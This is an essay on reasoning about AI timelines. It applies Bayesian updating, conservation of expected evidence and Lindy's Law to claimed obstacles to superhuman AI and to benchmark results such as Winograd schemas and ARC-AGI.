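Jumps often come in groups, which makes it easy to count the same evidence several times. Suppose AI systems master five benchmarks in one year, and each result is three times as likely if no key obstacle remains as it is if one does. If the results were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 3^5, or 243, and the probability that the obstacle remains would fall from 70% to about 1%.

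But suppose the systems mastered all five benchmarks because of one new training method, which works wherever a computer can check the answer. After the first result, the other four are likely whether or not an obstacle remains. Say each has a 95% chance if no obstacle remains and a 90% chance if one does. Together, they multiply the first ratio of 3 by only (0.95/0.90)^4, or 1.24. The probability of an obstacle falls from 44% after the first benchmark to 39% after all five.

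The right ratio for each new result takes the earlier results as known:

P(new result | earlier results, no obstacle) / P(new result | earlier results, obstacle)

Many recent gains in coding and mathematics come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so another coding record provides little new evidence. A comparable gain in choosing research questions, where no automatic check exists, would provide much more.

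### Conservation of expected evidence

In each row of the table, the probability of the obstacle goes down if the jump happens and up if it doesn't, except in the last row, where the jump is uninformative. If q is 20%, there is a 32% chance of ending up at 44% and a 68% chance of ending up at 82%, and the average is exactly 70%. Yudkowsky (2007) calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the prior. In symbols,

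P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

His example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a bad life as proof that an accused woman was guilty, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches pretend to be virtuous. A sceptic about AI makes the same mistake if they treat every failure as proof of an obstacle and every success as proof that the task was easy. Believers in rapid progress can make it too, by treating both jumps and quiet years as signs that superhuman AI is near.

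A person who breaks the rule can often spot it by imagining how her belief would change in the future. Suppose she is 70% confident that the obstacle remains, but thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will pass a certain test next year, which would lower her confidence to 44%. Even if a failure would make her certain that the obstacle remains, her average future confidence is 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 1, or about 55%. Unless she changes one of her other numbers, she should lower her confidence to 55% or less before the test.

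The rule applies only to the average update, though people often overstate it as saying that a rational person can never predict which way her next update will go. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give the example of a coin that is either fair or biased by some unknown amount. After five heads in a row, the probability of bias has risen from 50% to 84%. The next toss has an 80% chance of being heads, which would raise the probability of bias to 90%, and a 20% chance of being tails, which would lower it to 60%. The probability of bias will most likely rise, but there is no reason to raise it in advance, because a fall is a quarter as likely as a rise and would be four times as large.

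### Updates that a forecaster can see coming

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) noticed that people who weren't worried about an AI catastrophe became worried each time they tried an impressive new model, even when they had expected it to be impressive. This had happened to him too. He argued that if people can predict what they will see, they should be worried already.

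He illustrated the mistake with GPT-6, which was years away when he wrote. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it isn't. Her risk estimate today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But when asked for a number, she may say 10%, because the future model feels abstract. If GPT-6 then comes out and is scary smart, she jumps to 50%, even though she had already thought that outcome likely.

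Carlsmith had made a similar error in a 2021 report. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, the numbers implied that if he ever faced such systems, he would think the risk was only about 8%. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more afraid than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

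He also points out that if a belief now has probability p, the chance that it will ever reach x times p is at most 1/x, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average future belief above p. Someone who gives a 2% probability to the claim that nothing is missing from present methods should therefore think there is at most a 10% chance that she will ever give it 20%. If she can easily imagine a demonstration in the next few years that would take her to 20%, her current 2% is probably too low.

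The same limit applies to how often beliefs can swing. A LessWrong commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated that a rational person has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% confidence and back ten times in a row.

A steady drift in belief is sometimes reasonable, as Carlsmith shows with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. Her risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. She shouldn't raise her estimate yet, because there is a 20% chance that the sign will be there and the risk will fall to zero. If the sign is missing, it is reasonable for her estimate to rise to 10%, but a jump to 50% would mean she had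 made a mistake.

There are two reasons not to apply the rule mechanically. First, a person may expect her future self to be irrational. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will overestimate the risk of a crash once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate today. Second, the old estimate may have been bad, in which case staying close to it for consistency would preserve the mistake. Carlsmith advises people in that position to say "oops" and move to the best estimate they can make.

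The argument is also a reason not to overreact to a jump. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, Carlsmith said that it makes sense to become more worried when progress is surprising, but not to become dramatically more worried when progress is what you expected. For example, someone who had refitted METR's curve in January 2026 had little reason to change her mind when METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview.

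### Testing a record of changing beliefs

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of a forecaster's updating that outsiders can use even if they don't know what evidence she saw or how she should have interpreted it. The test is based on the idea that a rational person who changes her mind a lot should, on average, be learning a lot.

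They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the probability she gives to an event. It is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when she is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, take a change from π to a new probability π′. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to

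(2π − 1)(π − π′)

Conservation of expected evidence says that the average value of π′ is π, so the average of this expression is zero.

Suppose an onlooker is estimating the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 3/16.

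Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that an obstacle remains at 70%, drops to 44% after an impressive launch, returns to 70% when the excitement fades, and then repeats the cycle. Her total movement, the sum of her squared changes, is 4 × 0.26², or 0.27. She is as uncertain as when she began, yet she has moved more than the 0.21 that a rational person starting at 70% would average on the way to certainty. She is probably reacting too strongly to each piece of news, or forgetting what she knew before it.

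One person's record seldom proves much, because a rational person can be unlucky in the evidence she sees. For someone who starts at 50%, expected movement is 0.25, but under the researchers' bound they can reject rationality with 95% confidence only if movement exceeds 2.69. The test is more useful with many forecasts. When the researchers applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In sports betting markets, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

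The test mainly detects beliefs that fall back towards 50% too often. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one answer, which is the mistake Carlsmith worries about. Their test also doesn't work on a forecast that gives only an expected date. A probability stays between 0 and 100%, so a swing of 50 percentage points is always large. But whether a ten-year swing in someone's expected date for superhuman AI is large depends on how uncertain they were about the date, which most people don't state.

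### When the same estimate can be right every time

Expected dates can also seem irrational when they are sound. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, which takes twenty rolls on average. A failed roll doesn't change the odds of the next one, so the expected wait is still twenty rolls. Just before the winning roll, an honest forecaster will therefore say she expects to need twenty more, when she needs only one. She could have predicted from the start that this would happen, but she can't prevent it.

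Her estimates follow the rule about averages. At the start, she expects the 1 to come on roll 20. There is a 1 in 20 chance that it comes on the first roll. Otherwise, her estimate moves to roll 21. The average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 21, which is 20. Her estimate moves one roll later 95% of the time, but she has no reason to change it in advance.

If superhuman AI depends on a single breakthrough with a 5% chance of happening each year, experts could say "about twenty years" for decades, including the year before the breakthrough, without making a mistake. So a forecast that never gets closer doesn't prove bias or show that the event is far away.

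A forecaster who says a breakthrough is about twenty years away, without claiming to know the schedule, should give it a 5% chance of happening next year and a 23% chance within five years. If she rules out the next five years, she is claiming to know something about the schedule, and her estimate of the time remaining should shrink as those years pass. Her 5% could also be wrong. One breakthrough isn't enough to test that number, but she can check her record on many smaller predictions. If she regularly gives advances a 5% chance of happening within a year and 15% of them do, she is underestimating the pace of progress.

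The die is also a special case because a failed roll gives no information about the next one, whereas a result in AI research often gives information about later ones. Suppose a forecaster says three abilities are missing and researchers will find them one after another, taking an average of twenty years each. She should expect to wait sixty years. When researchers find one of the three, her estimate of the remaining wait should fall to forty. If it stays at sixty, she should explain what new obstacle she has found, or why she now thinks the other two are harder.

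Even without visible progress, her estimate should stay constant only if she knows how many sides the die has. If she thinks it is equally likely to have 20 sides or 100, she initially expects to wait 60 rolls. After 20 failures, the 100-sided die has become more likely, and her expected wait should rise to about 76. Similarly, someone who is unsure how hard the missing breakthrough is should lengthen her forecast during a long period without relevant progress, and shorten it after a jump that would have been unlikely if the problem were very hard.

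## What a claimed obstacle says and how it can be tested

How much a capability jump should change someone's belief in an obstacle depends on how likely the jump would have been if the obstacle were real. Estimating that requires knowing what the obstacle would prevent, and people who say that AI "doesn't really understand" often leave this open. They may mean that no system could learn to understand from the data it gets, or that language models can't but some other design could. They may also mean that bigger models won't understand without a new idea, or only that no system understands yet.

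| Strength of the claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No system can learn meaning from text alone | Any system that learns meaning from text alone |
| Impossible for this architecture | Language models cannot learn how the physical world works | A language model that does, at any size or cost |
| Out of reach of scale alone | Bigger models will not create new concepts | A bigger model that does, without a new method |
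| Unsolved today | AI needs far more data than a person to learn | A present-day system that needs no more than a person |

Researchers regularly solve unsolved problems, so the weakest claim by itself gives little reason to expect a delay in superhuman AI. Evidence for a weak claim, such as "models still fail at this", is not enough to support a strong one, such as "this approach is a dead end".

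### An argument for each strength

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that learning meaning from text alone is impossible in principle. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk, but then a bear attacks A, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus knows nothing of bears or sticks except which words appear near them, so Bender and Koller think it could not work out a useful answer. They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language, and a learner given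 only text sees the words but not what they are linked to.

The argument covers only systems that learn from text alone. Developers now train leading models on images too, and during reinforcement learning a model can run a program and observe the result. So the argument could be sound without identifying an obstacle for these systems.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question and got nonsense. Today's chatbots answer it with sensible advice. A defender can say that the chatbot still understands nothing and that the reader supplies the meaning, but then the claim no longer predicts anything AI will fail to do and has no bearing on when AI will outperform people.

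LeCun objects to the architecture of language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. The agent can then try out sequences of actions in the model before choosing one. A language model instead predicts the next token. LeCun also thinks it is hopeless to predict every detail of a video, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, so his design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. The main question is whether a network that learns to predict tokens builds an internal world model because doing so helps it predict. If it does, the architecture may not be an obstacle.

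TsviBT argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that more scale would not overcome language models' limits with new concepts. He thinks a model's concepts are fixed and partial. The model can combine them in new ways but can't rework them to fit a new situation, so a person will quickly pick up some analogies that the model can't use. More training adds more partial concepts, mostly ones already in the data, and he doesn't expect continual training to change this.

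TsviBT thinks models seem more capable than that because we apply to them an inference that works for people. If a person talks sensibly about an abstract area of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise the same structures elsewhere and could modify them. He thinks this inference fails for language models because developers have optimised them for tasks that are quick, easy to score and common in the data, while the work that would reveal deeper understanding takes a long time, is hard to score and has few examples.

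TsviBT also rejects the idea that AGI must be close once nobody can name anything blocking it. A bridge, for example, holds weight only because somebody engineered it to. Kokotajlo objected that things that grow do tend to succeed unless something blocks them, and that animal breeders got results while understanding very little about how their animals worked. TsviBT answers that breeders select from a stock that is already highly optimised, and AI developers have nothing like it. He also doesn't accept that a missing ability has arrived once a paper demonstrates some version of it. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, but he considers this a thin version of the play through which children learn.

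The claim that "some ideas are missing" is compatible with any particular result, so no single test can refute it. His claim about analogies is easier to test. Researchers could invent a concept after a model's training ends, explain it with a few examples, and see whether the model can use it in situations unlike the examples.

Sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example, is an unsolved problem. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while LeCun's figure for a typical training run is 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 200,000 times as much. This comparison shows a gap but gives no reason to expect it to last. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the stronger claim that data efficiency is among the problems scaling will not solve, and that claim needs a separate argument. The gap may also matter less than it seems, because a model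 that needed trillions of words to learn English may still learn a new game quickly afterwards. Efficiency in initial training and efficiency in learning new tasks later need different tests.

### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that asks what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar stays the same, so Levesque expected a machine to need some knowledge of how objects fit together.

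*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, sets out rules that exclude questions a machine could answer from word associations. For example, a question can't ask whether some women or their pills were carcinogenic, because "carcinogenic" is associated with pills and not women. At its strongest, the paper claims that anything able to answer a series of proper schemas would very probably be thinking.

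| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Best entry in the official contest | 58% |
| June 2018 | Google's language models | 64% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 71% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa, after training on similar problems | 90% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, without such training | 88% |

The contest had its own questions, and the later scores are for a standard set of 273. Guessing gets about half of them right.

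Around the start of 2017, when scores were between 50% and 60%, an expert on a conference panel was quite confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years, whatever techniques people used. The expert was right, but only by about six months, so even a sound two-year forecast was a poor guide to the third year.

The 90% score came after researchers trained RoBERTa, a Facebook model, on a new collection of some 44,000 similar problems, which Levesque's rules did not rule out. GPT-3 got its score without such training. OpenAI found 132 of the 273 schemas in GPT-3's training data, but leaving out the overlapping questions lowered its score by only 2.6%, so memorised answers explain little of the score.

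Davis and Morgenstern later joined Vid Kocijan and colleagues in writing *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had common sense. That conclusion is reasonable given the evidence, but it means giving up the claim that only a thinking machine could pass.

### The object on the moved table

In January 2022 LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something he thought AI could not learn from text. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no one had explained this in any text because it is too obvious, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

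This prediction was unusually clear because it specified the task and ruled out any help from scale. It needed no date, since a single success at any time would refute it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, could answer such questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an example of sceptics underestimating deep learning. Nobody had built a benchmark around the example, so there is no series of scores.

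The interview became text on the internet, so a model could have memorised the answer. Testing variants, such as a marble on a tray or a tablecloth that someone pulls away quickly, deals with that problem. A strict defender of the claim could also object that GPT-4 had learned from images, so it was not a fair test of text alone. That objection saves the claim about text but makes it irrelevant to models that learn from more than text.

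LeCun still makes his wider claim about training on text alone, and one failed example does not refute it. But the failure shows that he misjudged how much a model could infer from text that never states a fact outright. Stories about people bumping into tables and spilling drinks, for instance, contain the same physics. His next example of something text cannot teach should therefore count as weaker evidence.

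### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, in 2019. He thinks people confuse intelligence with skill. In his view, a system can become skilled at any task with enough practice, but intelligence is how efficiently it picks up a skill it has never practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only things that small children know, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

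In June 2024 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, asked Chollet how likely a language model was to score 80% within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical". He said a high score would not impress him if developers had got it by training the model on millions of similar puzzles. He would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting on the fly to something truly new.

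Six months later, o3 scored 75.7% on the test, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). That same month, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on the contest Chollet had co-founded, still called the test "undefeated".

Chollet wrote that o3 was a "genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to new tasks. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, but that was only a few hundred, and he had objected to training on millions. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also thought the result supported his view that scale was not enough. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored 5%, while o3 seemed to search through possible lines of reasoning before answering.

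Patel had already told him that many believers in scaling also thought models needed something like this, and expected it to be fairly simple to add. Chollet replied that it was "the important part". Both sides could therefore claim that o3 vindicated them, Chollet because something had been missing and the believers in scaling because it was added within months. Chollet's narrow claim has held up. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest version, reports that language models that don't reason before answering still did badly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. But his claim no longer helps much in judging what AI can do, because developers have added the reasoning.

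| Version | Date of result | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | about 20% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% or 87.5% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
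| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Most of the scores since June 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Contest entries had to run on very little computing power, so their scores are not comparable with those of the large commercial models.

High scores on the first two versions may partly come from the shortcut Chollet had objected to. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a sign that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A developer can also have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until it has practised on puzzles similar to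 any in the test.

The third version replaced the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them had finished. For each level the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. The human figure comes from a good but not exceptional player. A model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1% for the level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. Later levels count for more. A score of 30% can therefore come from finishing many games clumsily or a few games well.

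*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted in January that success on the test would require new abilities, including exploration, planning and memory. In March, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) took the gap between people and machines on an early version of it as evidence that AI lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, less than two months before GPT-6 Astra was released. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score "scandalous" and explained that the test needs a fluid kind of intelligence that AI struggles with.

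### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same private games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what information the model keeps between moves.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness of July 2026 discarded the private reasoning in which the model had worked out its plan after every move. It also dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

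The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI uses both features in its ordinary products. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Much of the model's apparent weakness therefore came from the test's settings.

Memory affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at the lowest reasoning setting (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

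ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. A score like 97.1% mostly measures how well people prepared the system for particular games. The Provider Adapter is different because its features are useful for any long task and it worked across nearly all the private games.

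Which score matters therefore depends on the claim. The 99.9% counts heavily against anyone who said that AI systems cannot learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do. The 62.7% suggests that the model is still not very good at deciding what to write down. For measuring progress between models, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly compares Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, both from the Standard harness. Many reports had compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which mixes the two. (ARC Prize's results page mixes them too, and does not say which harness produced the November scores.)

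ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels when run in the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting. It also invented a compact shorthand for recording each game's objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize calls these records symbolic world models, and they are some evidence against LeCun's view of the architecture. But the games have fixed rules and a small grid, while LeCun's argument is about the physical world, which is far harder to predict. The shorthand is weaker evidence against TsviBT's claim, because it may only recombine familiar ideas such as coordinates and lengths.

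The result also does not rule out the shortcut of training a model on large numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that developers could do this, and ARC Prize's account of Astra does not address whether OpenAI did.

### Moving the goalposts

When a system passes a test and sceptics say that something is still missing, their critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* made this accusation in September 2026 against Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, but after Astra's release he turned to ten requirements from a bet of his. Forrester thought several of them were closer to superintelligence. Marcus was answering Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had announced that AGI had arrived but had not defined it.

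The usual reply is that the test was always just a proxy. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge went further and argued that the test can only rule out human-level intelligence, so even a score of 100% would be irrelevant.

Anyone who counts failing the test against a model must also count passing in its favour, or they break conservation of expected evidence. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to a new model being as general as a person. She thinks such a model would certainly pass the test and a less general one would pass 30% of the time. Her probability would drop to zero if the model failed and rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or about 27%, if it passed.

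So the proxy reply is fair if the sceptic said in advance that passing would not be enough, and now drops any conclusion that the earlier failures seemed to support. If the sceptic had said that the task required the missing ability, a system then did the task without a forbidden shortcut, and the sceptic is still as confident as before, the accusation is fair.

Chollet handled this fairly well. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* notes that Patel praised him for setting a clear threshold, and when o3 passed it, Chollet said that everyone's intuitions about AI needed updating. He did shift his position a little. Patel (2024), in *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, asked him whether a score of 80% within a year would mean AGI, and Chollet began his answer with "quite possibly yes" before turning to what he would like to see. Six months later, o3 scored 87.5% and he said it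 was not AGI.

ARC Prize openly changes its tests to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a low score on a new version is weak evidence of a deep obstacle. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so they aim for a low score at launch.

How long the gap lasts is more informative. A system passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 after about five years, on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months, and on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months if the Provider Adapter counts. Chollet wrote in 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Few people would find those easy, so an AI's failure on them would not show the kind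 of gap he described.

### The two-year question

The expert who made the forecast about Winograd schemas was answering a question from Yudkowsky. The panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, and Yudkowsky asked its members for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was the Winograd forecast, and the other was that a robot could not put away clean dishes without breaking any.

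He concluded that most of the panel had no real model of future progress. He argued that someone who knows enough to rule out AGI for decades should find it much easier to rule out something for two years, and should have examples ready.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as TheZvi, agreed that most talk about AGI isn't based on models of progress. He called the question excellent but thought it was unfair to expect the panel to have answers ready and to judge them by their hesitation. To answer, a panellist would have to search every task AI can't do for the least impressive one, and guess whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%. Naming a task could also lead to AI doing it sooner, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might take it as a challenge. Panellists would risk embarrassment for little credit. Mowshowitz approved of the panel stopping to think.

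He also denied that long-range forecasts have to be based on short-range ones. Someone might expect AI to master one task after another for years and still think AGI requires a different kind of thought. A commenter objected that if no achievement would ever change this person's forecast, nobody could show the forecast was wrong.

Mowshowitz is right that silence on a stage proves little, but his defence is much weaker for someone who has written articles about an obstacle and had months to think. That person also doesn't need to find the least impressive task, because any task that the obstacle would prevent is enough for a test. If the missing ability matters only for work that AI won't attempt for twenty years, they can say so, but then they shouldn't offer this year's failures as evidence of the obstacle.

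### Writing a claim that can fail

A useful obstacle claim names a task, preferably one with new, unpublished examples. The Winograd schemas leaked into training data because they were a fixed public set. Unless the claim is that the task is impossible for AI, it also needs a date, because "not yet" is consistent with AI doing the task at any later time.

Anyone who claims an obstacle remains should list the forbidden shortcuts before seeing the result. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* reports that to win the 2024 ARC Prize, a program had to score 85%, finish within 12 hours on the organisers' computers, and work without the internet. After Astra, the rules should also say which harness counts. A minimal harness suits the claim that the model alone lacks an ability, but a forecast of what AI will do in the world should allow any general-purpose memory and tools that developers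 supply with the model.

Someone who claims an obstacle remains should say what result would change her mind, and by how much. Imagine a sceptic who is 80% confident that present methods cannot create new concepts. She proposes that researchers invent twenty concepts after a model's training ends and teach it each one with five examples. She predicts that by the end of 2028 no system will apply them to unfamiliar problems as well as ordinary people do. Her test allows general-purpose memory but not practice on similar invented concepts. She thinks a system would have a 10% chance of succeeding if she is right about the obstacle and a 60% chance if she is wrong, which makes the overall chance 20%. If a system succeeds, her confidence in the obstacle should fall from 80% to 40%. If none does, it should rise to 90%.

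## How long a missing breakthrough might take

Sceptics say AI cannot become superhuman without a new paradigm, meaning a broad technical approach as different from today's language models as they are from earlier AI. Even if they are right, it follows that superhuman AI is decades away only if new paradigms are rare. Many people draw that conclusion but seldom say how rare they think new paradigms are. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that even someone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

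### Alexander's argument

Alexander starts with the discoveries that led to today's language models. Researchers developed neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of artificial neurons) in 1967, and modern deep learning in 2010. The transformer followed in 2017, chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024.

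Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off. The human brain is a neural network, so he expects AGI to be one too, and probably to use deep learning. LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from language models, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander therefore thinks the breakthrough the sceptics say is missing would be about as big as the transformer, or perhaps as big as deep learning.

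He estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote and deep learning was sixteen, so he expects to wait about nine more years for another advance like the transformer and sixteen for another like deep learning. But he gives a 25% chance that the first will come within three years, and the same chance that the second will come within five. People who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect it to take about that long.

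### Lindy's Law and its formula

Say that a years have passed since the last advance, and that today is a random moment in the gap between that advance and the next. The fraction of the gap that has already gone by is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years if the whole gap is no longer than a + t, which means that the fraction gone by is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t), so

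P(wait no longer than t) = t / (a + t)

With a = 9 and t = 3, this gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years. The chance rises to 5/14, or 36%, within five years. It reaches 50% when t equals a, so Alexander's "nine more years" is a median. For an advance the size of deep learning, a is 16 and the chance reaches 25% after five years and four months. The formula gives no finite average wait, because very long waits are too likely.

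The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. It was eight years old, and he predicted that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, a range to which the formula gives a 50% chance. It fell 20 years later. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, also describes a test on 44 Broadway plays that were running in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within Gott's 95% range. (That range runs from 1/39 of a play's run so far to 39 times it, so it is hard to miss.)

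Ord points out that the rule can be well calibrated and still be useless. If you guessed, in every year of everyone's life, that they would live as many more years as they had already lived, half your guesses would be too high and half too low. But you would predict that five-year-olds will die at ten and ninety-year-olds at 180. You could make far better predictions from a table of human lifespans.

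So Lindy's Law suits someone who knows only the date of the last advance. Alexander accepts this in a companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), where he calls the rule a default for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that anyone who wants a different number should explain their model of AI progress. That is a fair demand of a sceptic who says "decades" without giving a reason, but it has less force against one who has studied the missing ability and can explain why it is harder to develop than the transformer was.

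### One breakthrough or several

A simpler model assumes that transformer-sized advances arrive at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance of at least one within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/9), which is 43% for five years. Lindy's Law gives only 36%, because it allows for a much lower true rate.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) starts with a prior that treats every order of magnitude of the rate as equally likely. After *a* years with one advance at the start, the probability density of a rate λ is a·e^(−aλ). The chance of no advance in the next *t* years is e^(−λt) for a given rate, and averaging that over all the rates gives a/(a + t), which is Lindy's Law again. The average rate is still one in nine, but each year without an advance lowers it, as each failed roll did for the die with an unknown number of sides.

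Both calculations assume that one breakthrough is enough. If researchers need two, and cannot start on the second until they have the first, the constant-rate chance is

P(two within t years) = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x), where x = t/9

For five years this is only 11%.

| Breakthroughs needed, one after another | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 67% | 89% |
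| 2 | 11% | 31% | 65% |
| 3 | 2% | 10% | 38% |

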